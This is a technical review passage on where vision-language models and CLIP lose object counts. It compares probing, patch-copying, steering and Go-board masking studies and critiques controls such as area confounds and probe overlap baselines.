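Fu and colleagues ran their probes only on the images of coloured dots. At each layer, they fitted one linear classifier to the average of the patch tokens and another to a global token, such as the class token. The classifiers on the patch average predicted the number of dots well from the early layers on. The global token was uninformative at first but caught up in deeper layers. By the end of the encoder, the number of dots was decodable in weak and strong models alike. They report similar patterns for all seven models, so a model with a low score, such as CLIP, may still encode the number of dots in its image vectors.

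In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues studied two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models. They made four sets of 1,170 images with one to nine circles, squares or triangles, varying whether colour and shape differ within an image. An appendix reports that encoder probes did better on the average of all tokens than on the last token alone in all four sets. The last token belongs to one corner of the image, so it can contain the count only if attention has brought information there from the rest of the image. Probes with a hidden layer often reached their best score by the fifth to tenth layer. In the Qwen3-VL encoders, the scores fell again after the middle layers, much as Aota and colleagues found for AugReg on varied backgrounds.

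*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna et al., 2025) tested five VLMs and two models that match images to captions, using images of one to nine shapes on a 9 × 9 grid. A linear classifier could generally count the shapes from the averaged encoder output. The exception was PaliGemma 2, where the classifier reached only 51% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Yet PaliGemma 2 itself counted more accurately than the other six models, at 74.86%, and a probe inside its language model reached 99%.

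PaliGemma 2's language model gets all its information about an image from the encoder's output, so the patch tokens must contain what it needs to count objects. But a linear probe evidently can't read the count from the average of those tokens, so the language model does much of the computation needed to produce it. Saying that the encoder supplies the count is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because the image's pixels determine the count too.

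### What the language model adds and loses

The studies disagree about where the count is lost. Fu and colleagues found that it became easier to decode with depth in the language model until the later layers. In those layers it degraded rapidly in weak models, while strong models retained more of it. Alghisi and colleagues found it intact after the last layer. In LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe on the final token's vector was almost perfect, but the model's own answer, computed from the same vector, was about 30 percentage points less accurate. They concluded that the output layer is the main source of errors. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the final vector was also more accurate than the model's answer when models counted repeated actions in videos.

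This gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can arise without any fault in the model, because the probe has an easier task. It chooses among only nine numbers and is trained on labelled examples of one type of picture, while the output layer has to score a whole vocabulary for every kind of question. CLIP scored far higher with a probe than zero-shot on satellite images for much the same reason.

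El-Shangiti and colleagues trained separate probes on the final token's vector at each layer of the language model to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong. Most types of count probe had F1 scores above 0.8. The true count was decodable at earlier layers than the answer, which fits the idea that the model represents the right count before it produces a wrong one.

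The exception was a linear probe that outputs a single number and rounds it. It failed in the later layers, where linear classifiers with a separate output for each count still worked. Shaffy and colleagues' analysis of softmax attention predicts this difference for a compressed code, because a classifier can separate unevenly spaced counts.

El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the weights of probes for the true count with those of probes for the model's answer. The score is 1 if the two probes use the same directions and 0 if one probe's directions are all perpendicular to the other's. It was close to 0 for probes with a hidden layer and for probes that read the count as an angle in a plane. Linear probes overlapped more, but still only to a limited degree. The researchers infer that information about the true count is only weakly connected to whatever produces the answer.

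However, the low overlap may be due to the probes. Each was trained on about 940 images, while the vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B have 4,096 numbers, so many different sets of weights would fit the same labels. Two random sets of nine directions in that space would have an overlap of about 0.04. The true count and the model's answer are also identical whenever the model is right. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 92% of the images in one set, so its two probes should have come out almost the same. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two probes for the true count, each trained on a different half of the images.

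The error probes are also hard to interpret. They worked well on the encoder's vectors, even though the encoder receives no question and gives no answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. The models make more mistakes on crowded images, so a probe can predict errors by telling crowded images from sparse ones. Probes on the language model could use the same shortcut. InternVL2-1B was wrong on 73.5% of the images in the set with mixed colours and shapes, so predicting an error every time would give an F1 score of 0.85 for detecting errors.

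Other results suggest that the language model improves the count information before anything is lost. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tested how well the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels could be decoded at different layers of several small models. In the encoder, small counts could be decoded well but not perfectly at short distances, and less well farther away. Accuracy rose sharply in the middle of the language model. For Ovis2.5 and pedestrians ten metres away, it rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16, after a correction for chance. Such a late jump suggests that the encoder had not already computed the count.

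Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, examined which patch tokens contain the count. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-VL, they copied the activations of selected patches from an original image into the model as it processed a simple placeholder image. They then asked the model how many objects there were and recorded the probability it gave to the original image's count.

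| Image size in patches | Object patches copied | Background patches copied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Patches without any object therefore contain information about the total, which the encoder's attention could have put there. According to the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the signal was stronger in background patches in the early layers of the language model and in object patches in the deeper layers. This is some evidence that the encoder spreads information about number across the image.

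But a second experiment points to the language model. Hasani and colleagues copied one object at a time, together with its surroundings. In reading order, the first object most often produced the answer "1", the second "2" and the third "3". The fourth more often produced "5" than "4", and the fifth produced "5". This running count probably comes from the language model, because each token there can attend only to earlier ones. The encoder's attention has no such order, so there is no obvious reason it would number the objects from top left to bottom right.

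### Gains with the encoder unchanged

Better evidence that the errors arise in the later stages comes from experiments that improve the answers without changing the encoder. Alghisi and colleagues trained only the output layer of each VLM, using either synthetic images or photographs. The synthetic training images showed different objects in different positions from those in the test images.

| Model | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
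|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

On average, this removed 44% of the errors on synthetic images but only 11% on photographs. The output layer is clearly one source of errors, but probably not the main one for photographs, where objects overlap and the model first has to find them.

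*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) contains a harder test. Each object consists of 10 to 15 equal blocks in 4 to 12 colours and is shown from two opposite sides. An answer is correct only if it gives the right number of blocks for every colour. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly for 3.0% of the objects, while people did so for 93.3%. A probe on the vectors that enter the language model predicted the right number of blocks for every colour in 65.0% of the objects. Fine-tuning the language model on 800 examples, with the image encoder frozen, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 68.6%.

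The fine-tuned model still didn't use its counts consistently. When asked which colours were the most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when the question included its own counts as text. It seems to work out the counts only when a question asks for them, so they aren't available for other questions about the same image.

A second prompt can also help. El-Shangiti and colleagues told the models that their answer was "definitely wrong" and asked again. When they did this for every image, whether or not the first answer was right, InternVL2-4B's accuracy on mixed colours and shapes rose from 34.62% to 50.85%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CountBench rose from 79.92% to 89.02%. The encoder processes the same image both times, so the information needed for the extra correct answers was already available the first time. But the method isn't reliable.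 InternVL2-1B's accuracy on the same mixed set fell from 26.50% to 23.50%, though it did better when the researchers used an error probe to decide when to ask again.

These results are strong evidence that many counting errors arise after the encoder. *Counting Circuits* also reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL only on synthetic counting images improved its results on other counting benchmarks by 8.36% on average. That gain would be evidence about the encoder only if the encoder had stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

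### Dots of one size

These results don't show that the encoder represents number as such, because the probe could be decoding covered area instead. The dots in Fu and colleagues' probe images are the same size as the baseline objects, so covered area rises in proportion to number. The twelve numbers are also far enough apart that an estimate of covered area always within 10% of the true value would identify every one of them.

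We would also expect early decodability from patch averages if the probe measured area. In Aota and colleagues' experiments, when all the discs were the same size, untrained networks gave almost perfect counts except for the smallest discs. It is especially doubtful that the probe counts separate objects in CLIP ViT-B/32. This model shrinks each image to 224 pixels on a side, which leaves the dots about 11 pixels wide, and divides it into only 49 patches, so with a hundred dots an average patch contains about two.

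Fu and colleagues could better test whether their probe tracks number or total area by training it on their existing baseline images and applying it to their images with constant total area. The total area in those images equals that of 100 baseline objects, so a probe that tracked only area would predict 100 every time and score 8.3%. A probe that tracked number would do about as well as on new baseline images. Fu and colleagues report neither this test nor a probe on an untrained encoder, and they call their probing evidence correlational.

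The synthetic images in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* also have objects of a fixed size. Their shapes differ in area (a circle covers 79% of the square it fits into, and a triangle with the same base and height covers 50%), but a linear probe can still use area. In the invented example with 196 patches, suppose circles add one vector to the patches they cover and triangles add another. A linear readout can then give each covered patch a weight that depends on the shape, so that every complete object contributes 1. The total is correct as long as size stays constant, although no part of the network has counted anything. The same argument applies to the shapes in Alghisi and colleagues' grid.

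In their causal tests, Hasani and colleagues made each object exactly the size of one patch so that no object would span several patches. The number of objects therefore equals the number of occupied patches, the arrangement that Che and colleagues found easiest for small ViTs. Some of the effects carry over to photographs. When Hasani and colleagues copied individual objects from photographs in the COCO collection, the model gave the object's position in the sequence an average probability of 0.38 and each of the other numbers 0.15.

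Alghisi and colleagues' near-perfect probes may also have done well by recognising arrangements from their training data. The test set consists of 729 arrangements, each drawn in 24 combinations of shape and colour. They used three-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on two thirds of the images and tests it on the rest. If they divided the images at random, the training data contained on average 15 of the 23 other versions of each test arrangement. The retrained output layer, which is also a linear readout of the final vector, did not have this advantage and reached only 81% for LLaVA-OneVision. In the block experiment, by contrast, the cross-validated probes never trained on an object that appeared in their test data.

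The appendices don't settle whether the encoder probes rely on number or area. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated their language-model probes on CountBench, where object size varies naturally, but they report encoder probes only for the synthetic sets. The block experiment requires a separate count for each colour, which rules out total area as a cue. But the blocks are all the same size, so the area of each colour still indicates its count, apart from the effects of perspective and overlap.

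Fu and colleagues' behavioural results provide the best control. Their four strongest models averaged 77.80% on baseline images, 79.09% when total area was constant, and 77.72% when the perimeter of the convex hull was roughly constant. A model that judged number by total area would have failed the second condition, so the encoders of these models must pass on more than total area. The same readout, the model's own answer, works in all three conditions. This is good evidence that the whole system responds to number, but it doesn't show whether the encoder has a count feature or only separates the objects well enough for the language model to count them.

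The three weakest models, which include CLIP, improved from 20.19% to 32.20% when total area was held constant. A likely reason is that the objects were bigger. In a constant-area image of four objects, each is 250 pixels wide instead of 50. Hasani and colleagues likewise found that InternVL3.5's accuracy on small, sparsely filled images rose from 46.20% to 74.22% when the objects grew from 14 to 56 pixels.

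### Steering towards the correct answer

El-Shangiti and colleagues recognised that a probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use, so they also intervened. They took InternVL2-1B's vector x for the final token of the prompt, at the layer where a linear classifier for the true count worked best. If y is the true count, ŷ the model's first answer and w the classifier's weights for each count, the edited vector is

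x′ = x + α · RMS(x) · (w_y − w_ŷ)/‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

RMS(x) is the length of x divided by the square root of its number of dimensions, and α sets the strength of the edit. At a moderate strength, accuracy on mixed colours and shapes rose from about 27% to 46%. Accuracy on two other sets rose by about 6 to 8 points. Random directions of the same length had little effect at low strengths and did increasing damage at high ones.

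The result shows that this direction influences the answer. But the formula contains y, so the researchers must know the correct count to steer towards it. If they put in a wrong count, the same method might make the model give that number just as readily. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model had the right count and failed to use it. Steering towards randomly chosen counts would be a better control than random directions, because it would show how much of the effect comes from controlling which number the model writes.

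The edits are also large. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried strengths (α) from 5 to 65. InternVL2-1B's language model has vectors of 896 numbers, so at α = 30 the added vector is as long as the original one.

Most importantly, the edit is made in the language model, after it has processed both the image and the question. A direction there that makes "five" more likely could represent a quantity or just the number the model is about to output. To show that a VLM uses a count feature from its encoder, researchers would have to edit that feature in the encoder's output and check that the answer changes to match. None of these studies did this.

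### CLIP and the order of written numbers

CLIP has no language model in which the count could be lost, but its text encoder plays a similar role because it produces the captions' vectors. Alghisi and colleagues' tests included CLIP ViT-L/14, which matched images to the right number 20.52% of the time, and CoCa, which scored 48.16%. CoCa learns to write captions as well as match them to images, and the version tested had extra training on the captions of COCO photographs.

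CoCa's better score is weak evidence that it can count a particular kind of object. Its accuracy on magenta circles was 58.7% when they were alone and 9.5% when nine other objects surrounded them. This may be because it responds to the total number of objects or the area they cover, regardless of which objects the caption mentions.

Fu and colleagues examined how the text side of each model arranges numbers. They gave it the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100, collected the vectors after layer 12, and found the direction along which these vectors vary most. They then compared the numbers' order along this direction with their true order using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and near 0 if they are unrelated. They also fitted a straight line and a logarithmic curve to the positions and measured each fit with R², the share of the variation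 it explains.

| Model | Rank correlation | R², logarithmic | R², straight line | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 71.28% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 77.21% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 83.97% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 77.73% |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 15.56% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 20.39% |
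| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 27.24% |

In CLIP, the numbers are only roughly in order, and CLIP is the only model for which a straight line fits better than a logarithmic curve. Fu and colleagues note that models with well-ordered numbers generally also count well, but this pattern depends entirely on the difference between the four strong models and the three weak ones. Among the weak models, those with better-ordered numbers count worse, and the model with the best order overall is the worst counter of the four strong models.

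The direction of greatest variation may also reflect something other than quantity, such as whether a number has one digit or two. CLIP could order numbers better along another direction, which this method would miss. *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* found a human-like pattern in CLIP's text vectors for small numbers of objects. The choice of layer adds uncertainty because layer 12 is the last in CLIP's text encoder but near the middle of the larger language models.

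CLIP could still choose the right caption if its caption vectors were only roughly in numerical order, because choosing a caption doesn't require the vectors to lie on a scale from 1 to 100. It would be more informative to measure whether the direction a probe finds in CLIP's image vectors lines up with the differences between the vectors for number captions.

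## Go boards: finding every object and still giving the wrong number

A probe trained directly on the count, like those of El-Shangiti and colleagues, may measure covered area instead of number. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the simpler task of detecting whether there is an object at one particular place in the image, then added up its outputs. They used images of Go boards and tested a small model they had trained from scratch, then Qwen3-VL-32B. The probe found nearly every stone, even on boards where the model gave the wrong number.

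Pang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder is not what limits counting, which seems right for these boards. But the researchers did the addition themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder represents the total.

### A small model that counts to 49

Go players place black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. The model had to count the black stones. The numbers of black and white stones differed by up to 30, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the total alone. Every stone was 14 pixels wide, the same as a patch, so each point on the board had its own patch.

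The small model is a two-layer ViT that passes its patch tokens to a two-layer text decoder. Both use vectors of 32 numbers and have two attention heads per layer. The decoder writes its answer one digit at a time, so "75" is a "7" followed by a "5".

The decoder first learned to count the letter c in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 c's. The whole model then learned to count black stones on boards with 0 to 49 of them, from 8,192 images per number. Pang and colleagues mixed in some of the text task so that the decoder would not forget it. By the end of training, the model had often answered "75" for a string but never for a board.

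The trained model counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. From 50 stones on, its accuracy was zero, apart from a spike at 99. The spike is probably an accident, because the model tended to write 9, 49, 90 or 99 for any crowded board.

### The hidden number and the two gaps

For each patch token z_i, a linear probe f outputs 1 if it detects a black stone and 0 if it doesn't. The hidden number, N_H, is the sum over all L patch tokens:

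N_H = f(z_1) + f(z_2) + … + f(z_L)

If N_G is the true count and N_P is the model's answer, the vision gap is |N_H − N_G| and the language gap is |N_H − N_P|. Here is an invented board with 16 points:

| Row | Contents | Probe outputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black, empty, white, black | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | empty, white, empty, black | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | white, empty, black, empty | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
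| 4 | empty, black, empty, white | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The hidden number is 5. If the model answers "3", the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 2. If the probe missed one black stone, the hidden number would be 4 and both gaps would be 1. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the probe missed a black stone and mistook a white one for black, the hidden number would still be 5.

In the small model, the vision gap stayed at about zero from 0 to 120 stones, although Pang and colleagues had trained the probe only on boards with up to 49. The language gap grew abruptly at 50.

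Its success on such crowded boards is not very surprising, because the probe makes 361 separate decisions per board, and each is the same kind of decision whether the board has 40 black stones or 120. The decisions are also easy. A black stone fills most of its patch with dark pixels, so a linear probe on the raw pixels would probably find the stones too. Pang and colleagues don't report this control or one with an untrained encoder, so the small vision gap isn't evidence that training taught the encoder anything about objects.

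They also trained probes on every layer of the encoder and decoder, again on boards with up to 49 stones, and report 100% accuracy on boards with 50 to 99. They conclude that the exact number is still present just before the decoder's output. However, a classifier with one output per count can't learn to predict a count that was missing from its training data, so these probes were presumably also detecting stones one patch at a time. In that case, the last layer still contains the position of every black stone, but not necessarily the total number.

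### Hiding stones from the decoder

Pang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder uses the tokens that the probe picks out. On boards with up to 49 black stones, they masked the tokens of *k* of them, chosen at random, so that the decoder couldn't attend to those tokens. If these tokens supply the count, the answer should fall by exactly *k*. It did almost every time they masked one, two or three stones, and slightly less often with four. For five stones, the paper gives a success rate of 77.2% in one place and 73.25% in another.

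This is good causal evidence that the decoder relies on the stones' own tokens. It also suggests that the decoder does the adding, because the masking came after the encoder had finished. If the encoder had already copied the total into other tokens, the decoder could have read it from them, and the answer might not have fallen. However, Hasani and colleagues found information about the total in background patches of Qwen2.5-VL, a much larger model.

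Pang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate with five stones to a shift in attention. A calculation supports this. Suppose the decoder spreads its attention evenly over the 361 image tokens, multiplies the share on black stones by 361, and rounds. With *k* of *n* stones masked, its estimate is 361(*n* − *k*)/(361 − *k*), slightly more than *n* − *k*. For 45 stones with five masked, this gives 40.6, which rounds to 41 instead of 40. If all counts from *k* to 49 are equally common, the answer falls by exactly *k* on every board when *k* is 3 or less, on 98% of boards when *k* is 4, and on 80% when *k* is 5. The real decoder may work differently, but its results look much like those of a weighted average.

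The masking results don't separate number from area, because masking a black stone also removes its black area. The white stones make the total area of all stones an unreliable cue, but the black area still matches the count perfectly.

### Are visual and written quantities separate?

In another test, the model received a board and a string and had to answer "True" if the board had as many black stones as the string had c's. The two counts were equal in half of the pairs. Training again used boards with at most 49 black stones, but the model was right more than 90% of the time on boards with 50 to 99. Its accuracy fell on boards with 100 or more, which neither the images nor the strings in training had covered.

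Pang and colleagues explain these results with the fractured magnitude hypothesis, which is that the model learns separate representations of quantity for images and text, with no common number space. On this view, the model can answer "75" about a board only if training has paired boards of 75 stones with that number. They argue that more data alone won't solve this and that models need an architecture or training method that enforces a shared representation.

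For further evidence, they switched off the decoder's attention heads one after another to find the smallest set that each task needed. In 95.7% of 6,400 cases, the set for counting stones and the set for counting letters shared no heads.

That figure is less impressive given that the decoder has only four heads. If each task needed just one head, chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. Image tokens and letter tokens are also very different vectors, so different heads would naturally pick them out. The MLPs that follow could still convert both results into a common code.

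The comparison test poses a problem for the hypothesis. If the model matches 75 stones with 75 letters by representing both quantities, then it must be able to relate the two representations, at least after training on comparisons. But it could also match them without representing either quantity. For example, the decoder could assign +1 to each black stone and −1 to each c, then average over all tokens. The average is zero whenever the numbers are equal, whether there are 20 of each or 75. Success on this test would then not be evidence of a sense of magnitude. This can't be the whole explanation, because such a method should also work above 99, where the model got worse.

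The decoder's digit-by-digit output may explain part of its failure to name large numbers. Answers in the image training ran from 0 to 49, so any answer that began with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 had only one digit. To answer "75" about a board, the decoder would have to continue after the "7", which it had learned to do only for strings. This would explain why "9" was one of the common wrong answers.

Adding boards with 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 stones to the training set would help decide between the explanations. According to the fractured magnitude hypothesis, the model should still fail on a board with 75 stones, because it has never been trained on one. If the problem is mainly with digits, it should often succeed.

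### Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards

Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6 × 6 boards with 0 to 20 black stones. The number of white stones was within five of the number of black ones. This model merges each 2 × 2 block of 16-pixel patches into one token, so they made the stones 32 pixels wide so that each again filled one token. They chose Qwen3-VL because the other open models they tried counted these stones poorly even when there were fewer than ten. They did not test photographs, and they acknowledge that real scenes could add recognition errors that the boards leave out.

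Qwen3-VL's accuracy at counting stones fell quickly above five and was close to zero by 15. When it counted letters in 36-character strings, its accuracy was perfect for small numbers and stayed above 50% for larger ones. Its wrong answers for strings were mostly off by one in a consistent direction, while those for boards were scattered widely around the true count.

The encoder lost a little information about the stones. The vision gap averaged just under 0.1, about the same as an error of one stone on one board in ten. The language gap was far larger and grew quickly above four stones. Probes on the language model were more than 99% accurate for the first 40 layers, and their accuracy declined slightly over the last 20.

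Qwen3-VL's encoder passes on where the stones are, but this is weak support for the fractured magnitude hypothesis. The small model had never been trained on an image with more than 49 black stones, whereas Qwen3-VL's training data almost certainly included many images of ten or fifteen objects with the number stated, so a lack of such examples is unlikely to explain its failure. The smaller Qwen3VL-8B also counted much better on Fu and colleagues' images, though it had only twelve answers to choose from. The white stones or the small size of the boards may have made the Go task unusually hard.

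Qwen3-VL may also have trouble reading the board point by point, before it has to name a quantity. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs a grid of coloured squares and asked them to write each square's colour as a digit. With three colours on a 12 × 12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35% of the squares right, about the same as guessing. Yet a small convolutional probe on its frozen encoder identified every square on a 32 × 32 grid. This task doesn't require counting, so the gap between the probe and the model's answers can't come from a missing number space. Pang and colleagues' prompt required similar reading, because it asked Qwen3-VL to write down the count for each row before answering.

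Huang, Qin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?*, using probes on basic tasks of this kind. They found that encoders usually capture enough information, but the text decoder often fails to decode it.

### Objects that cover many patches

On the Go boards, the patch grid separates the stones before the network processes the image, so the hidden number is evidence of individuation only in the easiest case. In a photograph, a dog may cover forty patches, and the encoder would have to group them together and keep them separate from the next dog's patches.

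Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this on photographs with a probe that takes two patch tokens, x and y, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The parameters W₁, W₂ and b are learned during training. Because most pairs of patches come from different objects, always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows each encoder's best layer.

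| Encoder (all ViT-L) | Accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 17.6 points |
| Trained on category labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% | 3.7 points |

CLIP's patch tokens contain information about which patches belong together, though less than DINOv2's. The masked autoencoder's tokens contain very little, but a smaller masked autoencoder had the lowest counting errors of the four pretrained models that Aota and colleagues tested on discs and polygons. The images and model sizes differed, but these results suggest that a regressor can decode an accurate count from an encoder that hardly groups patches into objects.

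The grouping is also weaker for patches that lie far apart. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe links two patches of the same object when they are *d* patches apart, and fitted the curve

P(same object) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For CLIP on COCO photographs, λ was about 7.6 patches and c about 0.42. The probability of a link therefore drops over the first dozen or so patches and then levels off at about 42%, so the probe often fails to connect the two ends of a large object.

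Objects of the same kind are a more serious problem for counting, because counting dogs depends on separating one dog from another. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probe was 12 to 14 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Controlling for distance or object size hardly changed the gap.

### From patch tokens to a single vector

Even an encoder that separated every object would not be enough for CLIP to count. In Pang and colleagues' small model, the decoder can attend to all 361 patch tokens, and it learned to convert them into a number by training on about 410,000 labelled boards. In CLIP, the class token would have to compute the total through attention-weighted averages, which limit how well it can add, and captions would provide little training for this.

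The patch tokens of a contrastive encoder may also be less precise than those of Qwen3-VL. The encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B started as SigLIP2, a newer version of the contrastive model SigLIP, and was then trained further with the language model. Zhang and colleagues ran their probe on the encoder from before and after this further training, using grids of three colours.

| Encoder | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 |
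|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 as released | 95.49% | 75.39% | 57.94% | 47.23% |
| After training with the language model | 99.93% | 100.00% | 72.31% | 54.81% |

On the 32 × 32 grid, each square fills exactly one patch, as on the Go boards, but the probe on the original SigLIP2 still got a quarter of the squares wrong. Adding up its labels would give a very poor count. If 75 of the 1,024 squares were black and the probe's mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong colours, it would correctly label about 56.5 squares as black and mislabel another 116.8 as black, for a total of 173.

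Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement after further training comes from Qwen3-VL's different position encoding and the charts and tables in its training data. Other contrastive encoders may do better than SigLIP2 on this test, but a vision gap near zero in Qwen3-VL is not good evidence that CLIP's gap would also be near zero.

The fractured magnitude hypothesis has a counterpart in CLIP, where a count in the image vectors may not align with the number captions. One way to test this is to tune only the text encoder on captions with the numbers two to five, then test it on captions with six to ten. If the tuned model succeeds, what the text encoder learned about small numbers carries over to larger ones. A failure would support the hypothesis only if a probe could still recover the larger numbers from the same image vectors.
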